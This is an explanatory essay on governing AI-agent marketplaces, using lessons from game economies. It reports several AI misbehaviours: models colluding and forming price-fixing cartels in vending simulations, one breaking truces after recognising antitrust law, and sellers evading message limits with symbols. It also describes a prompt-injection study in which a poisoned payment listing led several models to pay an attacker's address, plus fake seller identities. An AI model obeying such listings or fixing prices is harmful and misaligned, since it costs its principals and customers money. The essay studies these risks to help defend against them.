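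Warrants are optional, so a dishonest seller can decline to offer one. They work if buyers refuse to pay high-quality prices without them. They also depend on the simulation's judge, which was always right about a product's quality. In EVE's delivery contracts, the customer could make the delivery fail and collect the collateral. A dishonest buyer of freight data could likewise claim that correct prices were wrong. A marketplace that can't settle such claims cheaply shouldn't promise the stake to any buyer who complains.

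### Checking who gets paid

Even a careful agent can send money to the wrong party. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (Louck, 2026) examines three systems for missing identity checks and related flaws: CoralOS, a server that coordinates groups of agents; uAgents, a toolkit from Fetch.ai; and the sample code for AP2, Google's payment protocol. Louck counts 33 flaws, including one that is a chain of three others.

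The clearest example resembles the Steam scam. When CoralOS hires an agent on another server, it requests the payment wallet address from that server and accepts whatever address it receives. Louck ran the real CoralOS code against a false server, and CoralOS accepted the attacker's address as the recipient of the escrow payment. The test stopped before any money moved. In another test, a false directory gave uAgents the attacker's web address, and uAgents sent a message containing a payment credential to that address.

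In AP2, Louck found that one program checks the mandate, the signed record of what the principal allowed, but not who is presenting it. The protocol also doesn't enforce limits on who may receive the money. This evidence is weaker, because Louck ran only one of the 14 AP2 flaws against a working server and demonstrated the rest by analysing the code. Three of the flaws don't exist in the version written in another programming language. A company would be expected to harden sample code before using it, and Google's bug bounty programme declined the reports. Three others, including the unenforced limits on recipients, are gaps in the protocol itself, so better sample code wouldn't remove them.

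Louck separately tested whether models would obey a poisoned listing. The listing described a payment service and added that, for compliance or similar reasons, agents must send payments to the attacker's address. Each of eight models saw three versions of the text, for 180 trials per model:

| Model | Trials in which it chose the attacker's address |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% |
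| Mistral Large | 99% |
| GPT-4o | 68% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% |

Louck credits alignment training for the difference, because the small Claude 3 Haiku resisted and the larger GPT-4o often didn't. That is plausible, but the study didn't vary or measure any model's training. Resistance in one test also doesn't guarantee resistance in another, since Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of the manipulation in the Microsoft market but obeyed this listing every time. Even zero failures in 180 trials is limited reassurance, because it can't rule out a failure rate of up to 2 percent, and an attacker can show the same listing to every agent that searches.

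As a defence, the study proposes a program that sits between agents and the services they use. It requires directories to sign their listings, checks that a wallet belongs to the party claiming it, and rejects callers that aren't on an approved list. It blocked most of the attacks that Louck sent through it, passed all 10,000 harmless requests, and added well under a millisecond to each. But 14 of the flaws are in places the program can't inspect, and the wallet check works only if someone runs a service for looking up identities. A signature also proves only where a listing came from, so an honest directory would still sign a poisoned description submitted by a seller.

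### What replaces a second look

The trade window worked because players who looked twice often noticed that an item had been swapped. An agent that misreads an offer will probably misread it again, and any manipulative text in the description will still be there when it rereads the offer. Asking the same model "are you sure?" therefore protects an agent less well than the trade window protected players.

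A better version puts the terms in a form that ordinary software can compare. For example, the buyer's agent might offer one cent, payable to a specific wallet, for today's prices on 200 named routes in a set format. A short program then checks that the seller's offer has the same fields and values, and the language model can't affect the result. The payment signature must also cover these terms, which it doesn't in the common x402 scheme. Together, the check and signature prevent switched goods and changed wallets. They also make claims about the Michelin Guide irrelevant at payment, though such claims can still influence which seller the agent picks.

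Escrow can then release the money when the delivery passes a test. This works best for software, because the buyer can write tests for the code. The buyer should keep some of them hidden so that the seller can't write code just to pass them. For freight data, a test can confirm that all 200 routes are present but not that the prices are correct. Buying a few of the same prices from a second seller would catch invented numbers, if the two sellers have different owners.

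When no program can test the work, someone has to judge it. Mao and colleagues describe a commerce system from Virtuals Protocol, a platform for creating AI agents, in which specialised evaluator agents decide whether to release the payment. They point out that an attacker can then target the evaluator. There is still demand for some protection. The ERC-8183 proposal cites an unaudited figure of more than $3 million in trade between agents on that platform without escrow or verification.

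Evaluators that cost $1 per check are, like paid middlemen, impractical for one-cent lookups. The marketplace could instead check one in every 1,000 purchases at random, which lowers the average cost to a tenth of a cent per purchase. If a seller gains one cent from each bad answer, it will collect $10 on average before the first check catches it, so the stake it forfeits must be larger than $10. Buyers and sellers could also group many lookups into one job, but the buyer would then have more money at risk with a single seller.

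The last replacement is a spending mandate, which limits what an agent may do even if someone has fooled it completely. Besides the usual limits on payees and amounts, it should have an expiry date. The chief executive of the FIDO Alliance, which now looks after AP2, argues in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that agent commerce needs human authorisation and limits that others can verify cryptographically. The alliance has an interest in this argument because it develops such standards, but the argument is sound. The payment system has to enforce the limits, and Louck's finding about recipients suggests that writing them down isn't enough. A mandate also doesn't stop an agent from buying a bad one-cent table. It only keeps the loss to one cent, or to the daily limit if the agent keeps buying.

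### A warning from six banks

On September 22, 2026, Bank of America, Capital One, NatWest, ING, Commonwealth Bank of Australia and New Zealand's ASB Bank published principles for shopping by AI agents. They said their customers were enthusiastic, but warned that the technology was developing faster than standards and consumer protection. According to *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026), a Reuters story carried by The Express Tribune, the report found that people worry about agents buying the wrong thing, overspending or losing money to scams, and don't know who would help them.

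The banks described agents that ask for a customer's card details and type them into websites, so a scammer's site could collect them. They also warned that agents might steer shoppers towards payment methods with weaker protection. Banks earn money from cards, so they have an interest in making this complaint, but an irreversible x402 payment does give a buyer less protection than a card.

The banks plan to ask policymakers to require disclosure whenever an agent takes part in a purchase, more openness about how agents decide, and safeguards for customers' data. They also want an auditable record of what the customer asked the agent to do (PYMNTS, *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome*, 2026), which would serve much the same purpose as AP2's mandates. Pizzolato, in *Are banks falling behind on agentic commerce standards?* (2026), notes that payment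 companies are already proceeding without the banks.

The record matters most for deciding who bears a loss. CBA, a trade group for American consumer banks, has warned that the legal limits on a customer's liability for unauthorised payments may not apply when an agent is involved. If you give your card to another person who then buys something you didn't intend, you may have to pay for it, and the same could be true if you give it to an AI agent. A record of the instructions would at least show whether the agent exceeded them. But if the agent stayed within its instructions and a scammer fooled it, the record would count against the customer.

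## Handling cartels, monopolies and price collapses

A market can have sound money, accurate ratings and few scams and still produce bad prices. Sellers may form a cartel by agreeing to keep prices high. One party may corner a good, controlling so much of the supply that everyone else has to pay what it asks. Or sellers may undercut each other until none of them covers its costs.

### Two sellers and a hundred customers

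Suppose two agents sell freight reports. Each report costs $1 to produce, and each seller also pays $20 a day for servers. A hundred customers a day each buy one report from the cheaper seller, as long as the price is $3 or less. If the prices are equal, the customers split evenly.

| A's price | B's price | A's daily profit | B's daily profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $3.00 | $3.00 | $80 | $80 |
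| $2.90 | $3.00 | $170 | −$20 |
| $2.00 | $2.00 | $30 | $30 |
| $1.40 | $1.40 | $0 | $0 |
| $1.30 | $1.40 | $10 | −$20 |
| $1.20 | $1.20 | −$10 | −$10 |
| $3.00 | Closed | $180 | $0 |

The cartel price is $3. Either seller can more than double its profit by charging ten cents less, and then the other has to follow. Both lose money once the price falls below $1.40, but they keep cutting because the cheaper seller gets every customer and the servers cost the same regardless of how many customers a seller has. With ten-cent cuts, the price stops falling at $1.20. Eventually one seller runs out of cash, and the survivor becomes a monopoly and charges $3.

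Fear of retaliation can prevent the first price cut. Seller A gains $90 on the first day but then earns $90 a day less than under the cartel for as long as the price war lasts. Two sellers who both understand this can stay at $3 without speaking to each other, which leaves no secret deal for the law to ban. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) explains that American law has long relied on banning such deals to keep prices fair, and that doing so is no longer so simple.

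More sellers make a cartel harder to hold together. With five sellers, each would earn only $20 a day at a price of $3, and a seller that cut its price would gain $150 on the first day. The price war would cost that seller about $38 a day, so it would have to last four days to cancel the gain. But five sellers are closer to going out of business, because each needs a price of $2 to cover its costs when they share the customers equally.

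### EVE Online's technetium cartel

In 2012, building any advanced ship or module in EVE Online required technetium, a mineral that came only from certain moons in one part of the game's lawless space. In late April, after a fight over two of these moons, the alliances that owned most of the technetium moons formed the Organisation of Technetium Exporting Corporations, or OTEC.

According to EN24's *Moments in History* (2018), members controlled 90 percent of the technetium supply. They agreed to restrict it and not to attack each other's moons, and to some extent they defended those moons together. In May, three alliances assembled more than 700 pilots to protect one member's moon. Some members also tried to raise demand by paying players to destroy mining ships, because replacing them required technetium. The attacks destroyed ships worth about 2 trillion ISK in two months.

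In July 2012 CCP announced that an upcoming update would expand "alchemy", a set of recipes that replaced one moon mineral with another. It didn't ban the agreement or cap the price. The new recipe for Platinum Technite, a material that normally required technetium, used 100 cobalt and 100 platinum to make 20 units and returned 90 of the platinum, so each unit took five cobalt and half a platinum. If technetium pushed the price of a unit above the cost of those ingredients, players could make it without technetium.

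In *Tech is fine l2p*, CCP Fozzie described alchemy as a pressure valve and expected most of the recipes to go unused most of the time. This is a good design because the option of making a substitute limits what a cartel can charge, even when nobody is making it. But it doesn't bring the price down to a competitive level. OTEC could still charge slightly less than the substitute cost, and that cost would rise if many players started buying cobalt.

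In June 2013, CCP went further by changing recipes to reduce demand for technetium and adding new supplies of rarer minerals to randomly chosen moons. CCP Fozzie (2013) called the alchemy change "an unqualified success" in the announcement, *Resource Shakeup in Odyssey*. That August, a player posting as george harries (2013) noted in *Technetium and Nanotransistors* that material prices had fallen significantly and asked whether the cartel was the only reason.

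The supply changes probably ended the cartel's power, though EN24 reports that a growing dispute between two leading members had seriously weakened the pact. CCP had used a similar remedy before. *CCP Games introducing new economic measure in EVE* (Egan, 2008) reports that when a fixed number of blueprints made advanced items scarce, CCP let players invent their own blueprints.

### RuneScape's price limits

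RuneScape players could corner the market in a good without owning its source. According to Tip.it, groups called merchanting clans bought large amounts of one item, waited for the shortage to raise its price, and then sold, which caused a crash. People who had bought near the top lost money.

When Jagex opened the Grand Exchange in 2007, it required players to trade within 5 percent of an official market price, which moved with recent sales. Jagex's *The Grand Exchange* was too optimistic in promising "a stable economy that cannot be abused" by players manipulating prices. If a price band can move by 5 percent a day, a group that keeps buying can double the price in 15 days, although the band gives other players time to notice and produce more of the item.

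Price bands also took a lot of work. Jagex's staff tried to value more than 15,000 items, but the company admitted in *Future Changes to Recent Updates* that some starting prices were wrong and said it had formed a team to check them. A band set too low can stop trade, because nobody wants to sell below an item's real value. Players could not easily get around the bands by trading privately, since Jagex had also banned unbalanced trades.

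Jagex dropped the price bands when it restored free trade in 2011. It kept an official guide price, which could still move by at most 5 percent a day, but players were free to ignore it (*The Wilderness and Free Trade Return!*).

Old School RuneScape limited how much of an item each player could buy. Jagex's *The Grand Exchange* (2015) acknowledged that manipulation was "considerably easier" without price limits, so Jagex made the purchase limits strict at launch and price manipulation a reportable offence. The main game has similar limits, and according to RuneScape Wiki each player can buy ten pieces of dragon armour in total every four hours. That allows one player 60 pieces a day, but a clan with 100 accounts can buy 6,000. An agent marketplace would have to apply such a limit to each verified principal rather than each account.

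### Diablo III's auction houses

Trading in Diablo III worked too well, because players could buy better equipment for gold or real money instead of fighting monsters for it. Blizzard closed both auction houses on March 18, 2014, because they undermined the core of the game, which was to "kill monsters to get cool loot", as Hight explained in *Diablo III Auction House Update*. The game's director said the auction houses had made finding items "way too convenient", according to PC Gamer's *Diablo 3 auction house closing in March 2014*. Blizzard did not give the previous year's gold bug as the reason for the closure.

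This reason doesn't apply to an agent buying freight data, because its search doesn't need to be exciting. But a recent experiment suggests that easy comparison can harm sellers in an agent marketplace.

### Agents that undercut each other

*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulated five firms selling the same product for a year. A language model ran each firm, choosing its price and how much stock to buy each day. The firms could not send each other messages. Each firm paid $1 per unit and $2 a day in overheads. About 30 customers a day each looked at a few firms and bought from the cheapest. Firms that ran out of cash left the market permanently.

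When customers compared three firms, the results depended heavily on the model:

| Model running all five firms | Bankrupt firms | Final average price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | $3.42 |
| GPT 5.4 | 67% | $3.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | $1.94 |

The surviving firms charged the high prices, much like the $3 monopoly in the example with two sellers. The percentages come from only three runs with each model, so 87 percent means 13 of 15 firms.

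The researchers then told some firms to hold their prices above cost whatever their rivals did. Three such firms kept bankruptcies to 20 percent or less with every model when each customer looked at only one firm. But when customers compared all five, more than 65 percent of firms failed even if every firm had this instruction, probably because a firm charging one cent more than the cheapest then sells almost nothing but still pays its overheads. The simulation also taxed 5 percent of each firm's cash every day, so a firm with no profit would lose almost four fifths of its savings in a month.

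Karten and colleagues expect real markets to be worse because they are more complex. But differences between products could make real markets better, since customers don't all switch sellers to save a cent.

The researchers also trained a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results over many trial runs. It learned to hold its price near $2, and firm survival rose from 21 to 87 percent during training. Survival among untrained competitors also rose, from zero to 68 percent.

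That is an improvement, but it resembles a cartel. If the five firms shared 30 customers equally, a price of about $1.33 would cover their costs. The trained model also ranked first of 20 on the researchers' overall score. That score rewards stability, survival, profit and resistance to fraud but leaves out how much customers pay, so firms that fixed a high, steady price would do well on it.

### One owner behind many sellers

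A second market in the study had 12 used-car sellers and 12 buyers. One dishonest agent controlled up to nine sellers, gave them different writing styles, and advertised poor cars as good ones. It replaced any identity whose reputation fell too low.

With nine fake sellers, the dishonest agent took only 10 to 17 percent of revenue because buyers became suspicious. But buyers also bought less from everybody, and bids fell from about ten per round with three fake sellers to six with nine. Prompting buyers to check prices and reputations reduced the dishonest agent's share by about 30 percent when it controlled six sellers.

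Training raised the detection rate from 88 to 92 percent. The trained buyer still bought 11 percent of the fraudulent offers and only 17 to 33 percent of the honest ones, so part of its success came from rarely buying anything.

The same trick could hide a monopoly. Each buyer saw five random listings, and with nine fake sellers out of 12, on average nearly four of the five listings would have had the same owner. The prices would still look competitive to a buyer comparing them.

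### Agents that agree on prices

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether sellers collude more when they can talk to each other. In a double auction, buyers and sellers both post offers, and a trade happens when a buyer offers at least as much as a seller asks. Five sellers had costs of $80, and five buyers valued the product at $100. Each could trade one unit in each of 30 rounds. Language models played both sides, and in some sessions each seller could send the other sellers one message per round.

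| Sellers' situation | Average trade price | Total seller profit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 |
| Messages and a monitor | $86.24 | $365 |
| Messages and pressure from the chief executive | $96.26 | $378 |
| Messages, monitor and pressure | $96.16 | $450 |

Messages raised prices by about $3, and the sellers' written reasoning showed more attempts to coordinate. But the sellers earned less because they held out for prices that buyers often refused. With ten sessions per condition, the margins of error overlap for both price and profit.

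The study treats any price above $90, the midpoint between the sellers' cost and the buyers' value, as higher than the competitive price. But with five identical buyers and five identical sellers, any price from $80 to $100 would balance supply and demand, so $90.52 is weak evidence of a cartel, and the sellers' messages are better evidence.

The chief executive's message, which threatened to decommission agents that didn't maintain healthy profit margins, had about twice the effect of letting sellers talk. A seller might keep its price up after such a threat without colluding.

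Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) give another reason for caution in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*. They repeated a 1962 experiment with 11 buyers and 11 sellers who could not send messages. The competitive price was $2, and human traders had come within a few cents of it by the fifth round. In that round, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged $2.24 and GPT-5.4 averaged $1.82. GPT-5.4's traders mostly moved their offers a cent at a time and often ran out of turns, completing 3.5 trades on average when six would have been ideal. Agrawal and colleagues cite one-cent price cuts as an example of how colluding sellers signal to each other, but here such small changes seem to have been just the way these models haggle.

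The evidence of deliberate collusion is stronger in Vending-Bench Arena, a test by the AI safety company Andon Labs. Several models run competing vending machines for a simulated year, and can email, trade with and pay one another. They are scored only on their final bank balance. Futurism reported in February 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a cartel to fix prices. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that the newer model still joined cartels, but less often than its predecessors.

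The improvement didn't last. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to propose price collusion when it competed with Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5. In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 for Opus 4.8.

In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 competed with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in a vending simulation. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Opus 5 broke 11 truces, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 recognised that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but later proposed setting price floors and dividing up products.

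TechFeed reports final balances of about $7,400 for GPT-5.6 Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3. Vending Times reports $11,182 for Opus 5, but that was its average when it ran a machine without competitors. The gap between Opus 5's two figures suggests that the broken agreements left at least some competition in place.

### Why the experiments disagree

The number of sellers can't explain the main disagreement, because Karten et al. and Agrawal et al. both used five. A bigger difference is how much a seller gains by cutting its price. In Agent Bazaar, the cheapest firm could take most of the customers. In the double auction, each seller could sell only one unit per round and there were enough buyers for all of them, so sellers had little reason to undercut each other.

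Communication also matters. Vending-Bench models can negotiate by email, while the Agent Bazaar firms saw only prices and their own results. Instructions can have a larger effect, as the chief executive's threat shows. The choice of model can matter as much as any of these, since no Claude Sonnet 4.6 firms failed in the market that bankrupted most of the Gemini firms.

Researchers also judge similar prices differently. Karten and colleagues treat Sonnet's price of $1.94, nearly twice the unit cost, as a healthy result, but a researcher looking for collusion might have called it a cartel price. So a marketplace operator should look at what sellers said and how they reacted to price cuts before accusing them of collusion.

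### Which tools would help

Price bands are useful against sudden jumps but bad at breaking cartels. If two sellers are charging $3, a 5 percent band would forbid a newcomer from charging less than $2.85. A minimum price of $1.40 would stop the two sellers from ruining each other, but the operator would have to know their costs and would be fixing prices for competitors, as a cartel does. A pause after an extreme price change is safer.

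Trading fees mainly deter people who buy to resell. Jagex charged players 10 percent to resell a bond, partly to discourage excessive speculation, according to *An Important Message from Mod MMG*. An agent that buys freight data usually uses it instead of reselling it, so a fee would only raise the price. Charging sellers who change prices too often would be a better way to slow an undercutting spiral.

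Message limits are worth having inside the marketplace, but agents can easily evade them. In the double auction, the monitor limited sellers' messages to five characters after it detected clear collusion, and some sellers then sent "~" or "↓" to suggest keeping or lowering prices. Prices fell, but the experiment can't separate the limit's effect from the warning's. Neither had much effect once the chief executive demanded higher margins. Agents can also talk on other services. It may be more useful to keep the messages as evidence and hold principals responsible for agreements their agents make.

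Slower clearing, in which the marketplace collects offers and processes them together, can weaken a cartel if it also delays retaliation. In the example with two sellers, a seller that cuts its price gains $90 a day until its rival responds. That comes to about a tenth of a cent if the rival responds within a second, and $630 if prices stay fixed for a week. Fixed prices would also slow a downward price spiral, but sellers couldn't respond quickly when their own costs changed.

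Sealed offers, which only the buyer can see, avoid that problem and make it harder for a cartel to notice who has broken its agreement. But they would work poorly with ordinary x402 payments, because the public ledger shows how much each seller received, and a cartel could use it to check on its members.

Changes to supply weakened OTEC the most, but a marketplace operator usually can't create more of a scarce good, such as computing chips or a company's private freight records. It can pay for a second source of data or make it easier for new sellers to join. Easier entry conflicts with the deposits and waiting periods that keep out fake sellers, since those also protect established sellers from new competition. An operator worried about a cartel could lower the deposit for newcomers with a verified owner.

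New sellers make a price collapse more likely, so the marketplace should also avoid sending every customer to the cheapest offer. It could rank sellers partly on tested quality, and buyers who need a service every day could split their orders between two independent suppliers. Sellers would then gain less from each price cut, and buyers would still have a supplier if the other failed.

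## Sharing power over the rules

Capping prices, seizing copied gold and banning a seller all require somebody with the authority to do it. In a virtual world the operator normally has all of it, but some operators have shared part of this power:

| Who decides | Experiment | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The group itself | Habitat, 1980s | Players elected a sheriff who never received any powers |
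| Direct votes | LambdaMOO, 1990s | Voters passed dozens of laws, but the administrators took back the final say |
| Elected advisers | EVE Online, since 2008 | The council still exists and can't overrule the company |
| Juries of users | League of Legends, 2011–2014 | The company replaced the juries with software |
| The operator alone | Counter-Strike 2, 2025 | One update cut the market value of players' items by nearly a third |

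### Habitat's sheriff

Habitat's designers imposed very few rules and wanted players to work out their own. Avatars could shoot each other and snatch things from each other's hands. A dead avatar reappeared at home without the things it had been carrying. When one player began shooting people at random, others argued over whether this was a crime or part of the game.

The operators polled the players, who split 50–50. Morningstar and Farmer describe the rule confining theft and gunplay to areas outside the city as a compromise reached after the poll. In his 1988 account, Farmer says that the rule came before the poll and that the random shootings took place outside town. The 1988 account is probably right, because Farmer wrote it soon after the events. In that case the poll didn't change the rules, but the rule was sensible because it gave each side somewhere to play.

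The rule did not stop all theft, because anyone could take an object that its owner had put down. Players suggested a sheriff, and three candidates debated in the town's meeting hall. The favourite had masterminded the vending-machine scheme that quintupled the money supply. Farmer, who ran the world, joined the debate anonymously and asked why anyone should vote for a man who had obtained his campaign money in such an unusual way, but the favourite won by a landslide.

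For weeks the sheriff had no powers, because the operators couldn't decide whether to give him a better gun, a jail or a court. They finally asked the players what should count as a crime and what the sheriff should be able to do, but the trial ended before they could act on the answers. Holding the election was easy, but the operators should have settled the sheriff's powers first, since only they could program them.

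### LambdaMOO's laws

LambdaMOO was a text-only world that Pavel Curtis ran at a Xerox research centre in California. Players typed their actions and could program new objects. Curtis and a few other administrators, called wizards, settled disputes until December 9, 1992, when he announced that they would do only technical work. By then, more than 800 people from almost 30 countries were connecting each week.

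The wizards stopped settling disputes between players before there was another way to settle them. *A Rape in Cyberspace* (Julian Dibbell) describes a case from March 1993, in which a player called Mr. Bungle used a program to make other people's characters appear to perform violent sexual acts. Players held a meeting but had no way to reach a binding decision, so one wizard reluctantly removed the character. *help manners* (Stivale, 1997) reports that Curtis then set up a system of petitions and votes.

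Mnookin describes the petition process in *Crypto Anarchy Cyberstates and Pirate Utopias*. A petition with ten signatures went to a wizard, who checked that it was suitable, precise, technically possible, safe for the system and unlikely to break real-world laws. The wizard could not reject it for being a bad idea. If enough players then signed, it went to a two-week vote and needed twice as many votes in favour as against to pass.

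Voters had passed 44 measures by February 1996. One let experienced players remove a badly behaved guest for an hour, and another let room owners ban people from entering. But the two-to-one rule blocked measures that most voters wanted. A proposal to make expulsion the recommended punishment for virtual rape failed with 541 votes for and 379 against, or 59 percent in favor.

The voters also created a court. Volunteers with at least four months' membership heard disputes and could order anything from community service to expulsion, though other arbitrators could overturn their decisions. In one case, a player named Yib, who kept the list of landing places for LambdaMOO's aircraft, refused to add another player's Swiss cheese helipad. The other player argued that the list had become a public utility. They settled when Yib agreed to publish her criteria and changed the program so that people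 could land on their own helipads even if she hadn't listed them. The settlement is a good model for a catalogue of agent services, because sellers can see why they were left out and buyers can still reach them.

The court was easier to exploit. Arbitrators could not hear a case involving anyone they had previously been in a dispute with. In 1995, according to Stivale, a player called Tchinek opened disputes against every arbitrator and then withdrew them all, which disqualified the entire court. The wizards fixed the software, and voters banned players from using several characters to get around the rules.

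### The wizards' return

On May 16, 1996, the wizards announced that they would make social decisions again. They wrote that the line between technical and social decisions "is not a clear one, and never can be", and that players harassed them whenever they misjudged it. They kept the petitions and the court but could now veto the results. They also refused to let voters elect wizards, because the people responsible for the computer would have to answer for whatever those wizards did.

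Players approved the change by 321 votes to 111, but 272 abstained. Some saw no point in voting on something they couldn't prevent. Others were relieved, because two factions had been fighting over whether LambdaMOO should have more law or less, and neither could win two thirds of the vote.

The wizards also promised to close LambdaMOO if a simple majority asked them to. When that vote came in March 1997, 95 players voted to close it and 1,406 voted against. Turnout, including abstentions, was the highest in LambdaMOO's history and more than twice that of the 1996 vote. Many people who ignored ordinary politics evidently still cared about the place, so low turnout doesn't necessarily mean users would accept anything.

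Checking identities did not solve these problems at MediaMOO, a similar world for media researchers run by Amy Bruckman. Members had to give their real names and have their research approved. In October 1993 they set up an elected council to advise Bruckman, with each councillor representing at least 15 people. The following year the council excluded a member because of accusations made on LambdaMOO, and some of the councillors were among the accusers. Bruckman reversed the decision, and the council dissolved itself that summer, worn out by its workload and unsure of its role. Stivale isn't a neutral witness, because he was friendly with the excluded member, but the councillors' conflict of interest is clear enough.

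### A Tale in the Desert

A Tale in the Desert, a 2003 online game set in ancient Egypt, had a similar system that lasted much longer. Players wrote petitions, and the most popular went to a vote. Andrew Tepper, the lead designer, then programmed the laws that passed. One law let players take over abandoned property. Players could also compete to become a "Demi-Pharaoh", who could permanently ban up to seven people.

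The game probably avoided LambdaMOO's deadlock for several reasons. It had at most a few thousand players, and they paid a monthly subscription, so creating fake voters was expensive. The world also restarted every year or two, which cleared away old laws. Tepper never pretended he had given up control, whereas LambdaMOO's wizards spent more than three years claiming to make only technical decisions.

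Jagex uses a simpler version in Old School RuneScape, where many changes need 70 percent of players' votes. But Jagex decides which changes to put to a vote, and it doubled the game's sales tax without holding one.

### EVE Online's council

In February 2007, leaked forum posts led a CCP developer known as t20 to admit that he had given rare blueprints to his own player corporation, which belonged to Band of Brothers, then EVE's most powerful alliance. With the blueprints, the corporation could make ships and equipment that few others could, so they were worth far more than a single item. CCP set up an internal affairs team to watch its staff, but rival players continued to accuse the company of favouritism.

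CCP then promised an elected council whose members would travel to Iceland and examine how the company worked. By the first election, in 2008, the Council of Stellar Management had become mainly an advisory body on game design. About 11 percent of eligible accounts voted to fill its nine seats. Turnout rose to nearly 17 percent in 2012, when the leader of one large alliance received about 10,000 of the 59,000 votes. Each account had a vote, so players who paid for several accounts could vote several times.

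The council was most visibly useful in 2011. CCP had begun selling decorative clothing at high prices, and a leaked company newsletter discussed selling items that would affect combat. Players protested and cancelled subscriptions. CCP flew the council to Iceland, and the two issued a joint statement that CCP had no plans to sell combat advantages. The lost subscriptions probably persuaded CCP more than the councillors did, but the council gave CCP someone to negotiate with.

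Giving players confidential information also creates new insiders. One councillor resigned in 2009 after trading on advance knowledge of a change to the game. In 2019, CCP banned another for allegedly leaking secrets, then found that it had been wrong, apologised and reinstated him. An agent marketplace with a similar council should ban councillors from trading on what they learn and let an outsider review accusations against them.

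The arrangement has lasted, and players had elected a new council by November 2026, according to wilhelm2451. The council gives CCP early criticism from people who know the game well. But it is a weak safeguard against favouritism, because councillors see only what CCP shows them. The internal affairs team is better placed to catch another case like t20's, if CCP lets it publish what it finds.

### League of Legends' Tribunal

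In 2011, Riot Games opened the Tribunal, which let players judge one another in League of Legends, a team combat game in which strangers often abuse each other. Experienced players read the complaints and chat records from a case and voted to punish or pardon the accused. Riot decided the penalty. Reviewers did not meet or discuss the cases.

Players cast about 47 million votes in the first year and found roughly half of the accused guilty. The researchers Jeremy Blackburn and Haewoon Kwak later collected more than 10 million reports against 1.46 million players, too many for any company's own staff to read.

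Riot's staff reportedly agreed with about 80 percent of verdicts. That is decent for volunteers, but if staff were always right, one verdict in five was wrong. Staff surely made mistakes too, so this is only a rough estimate of the error rate. At first, Riot also paid reviewers a little game currency when they voted with the majority. This encouraged them to guess how others would vote, which they could do quickly without reading the case.

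Riot closed the Tribunal in 2014 and moved to automated penalties that could follow within minutes of a match. The Tribunal often took weeks, by which time a player might have forgotten the offence. Juries are even slower relative to the speed at which agents act, but they would suit appeals against a ban or a confiscated deposit, where a fair answer is worth waiting for.

### When the operator moves the market

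An operator can do harm without favouring anyone. Until October 2025, players of Counter-Strike 2 could get knives and gloves, the game's most valuable decorations, only by opening boxes with very low odds or buying them from another player. On October 22, Valve changed "trade-ups", in which a player exchanges several items for a rarer one. Players could now exchange five weapons of the "Covert" grade for a knife or a pair of gloves.

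Suppose a knife sold for $200 and a red weapon for $10. Players could buy five red weapons for $50 and exchange them for a knife, so they would keep buying until red weapons became more expensive and the extra knives lowered the price of knives. Prices moved this way within hours. Many knives lost around half their value, while some red weapons became several times more expensive.

News reports widely repeated figures from the price tracker Pricempire, which valued all the game's items at about $6 billion before the update and a little over $4 billion a day or so later, a fall of nearly 30 percent, or between $1.5 billion and $2 billion. This is not the amount of cash players lost, because trackers multiply recent prices by an estimated number of items, and owners could never have sold everything at those prices. The total also subtracts gains on red weapons from losses on knives, so the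 value of knives fell by more than the total did.

The change was good for players who wanted a cheaper knife. It may also have been good for Valve, because it takes a fee on Steam's own market, where listings have a price limit, and many expensive knives sell on outside sites. The worst part was that Valve gave no warning. Anyone at the company who knew about the change could have bought red weapons the day before, though there is no public evidence that anyone did.

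An agent marketplace could cause a similar loss by changing how it ranks sellers. It should announce such changes to everyone at once, say when they take effect, and ban staff from trading on them before the announcement. Prices would still move when the change was announced, but insiders would have no head start. Security fixes have to be an exception, because announcing a duplication bug a week before fixing it would give people time to exploit it.

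### Ostrom's conditions

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems that users had managed for generations without selling them or handing them to the state. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she listed eight conditions shared by the arrangements that lasted. A marketplace also has shared resources that a selfish user can spoil for everyone, including its ratings, its catalogue and its arbitrators' time.

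| Condition | Example from a virtual world | With cheap identities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clear limits on who may use the resource | MediaMOO approved each member | Breaks: one person can join many times |
| Rules that fit local conditions | Habitat allowed theft only outside the city | Holds |
| Users can help change the rules | LambdaMOO's petitions | Breaks: fake users can outvote real ones |
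| Monitors who answer to the users | LambdaMOO's arbitrators reviewed each other | Weakens: the monitors may be one person |
| Penalties that rise with repeated offences | LambdaMOO's temporary restrictions | Breaks: every offence can be a first offence |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | LambdaMOO's volunteer court | Weakens: one person can flood it |
| Outside authorities let users make rules | The wizards did, until 1996 | Holds |
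| Small groups within larger ones | Guilds and alliances | Holds if each group knows its members |

LambdaMOO had trouble with penalties even though newcomers had to give a working email address and wait for a character. A player called lucifuge2 kept moving other people's characters to unpleasant places. The arbitrator gave him a two-month "time out", but he had already received several punishments under other names for nearly the same behaviour. A later arbitrator expelled him.

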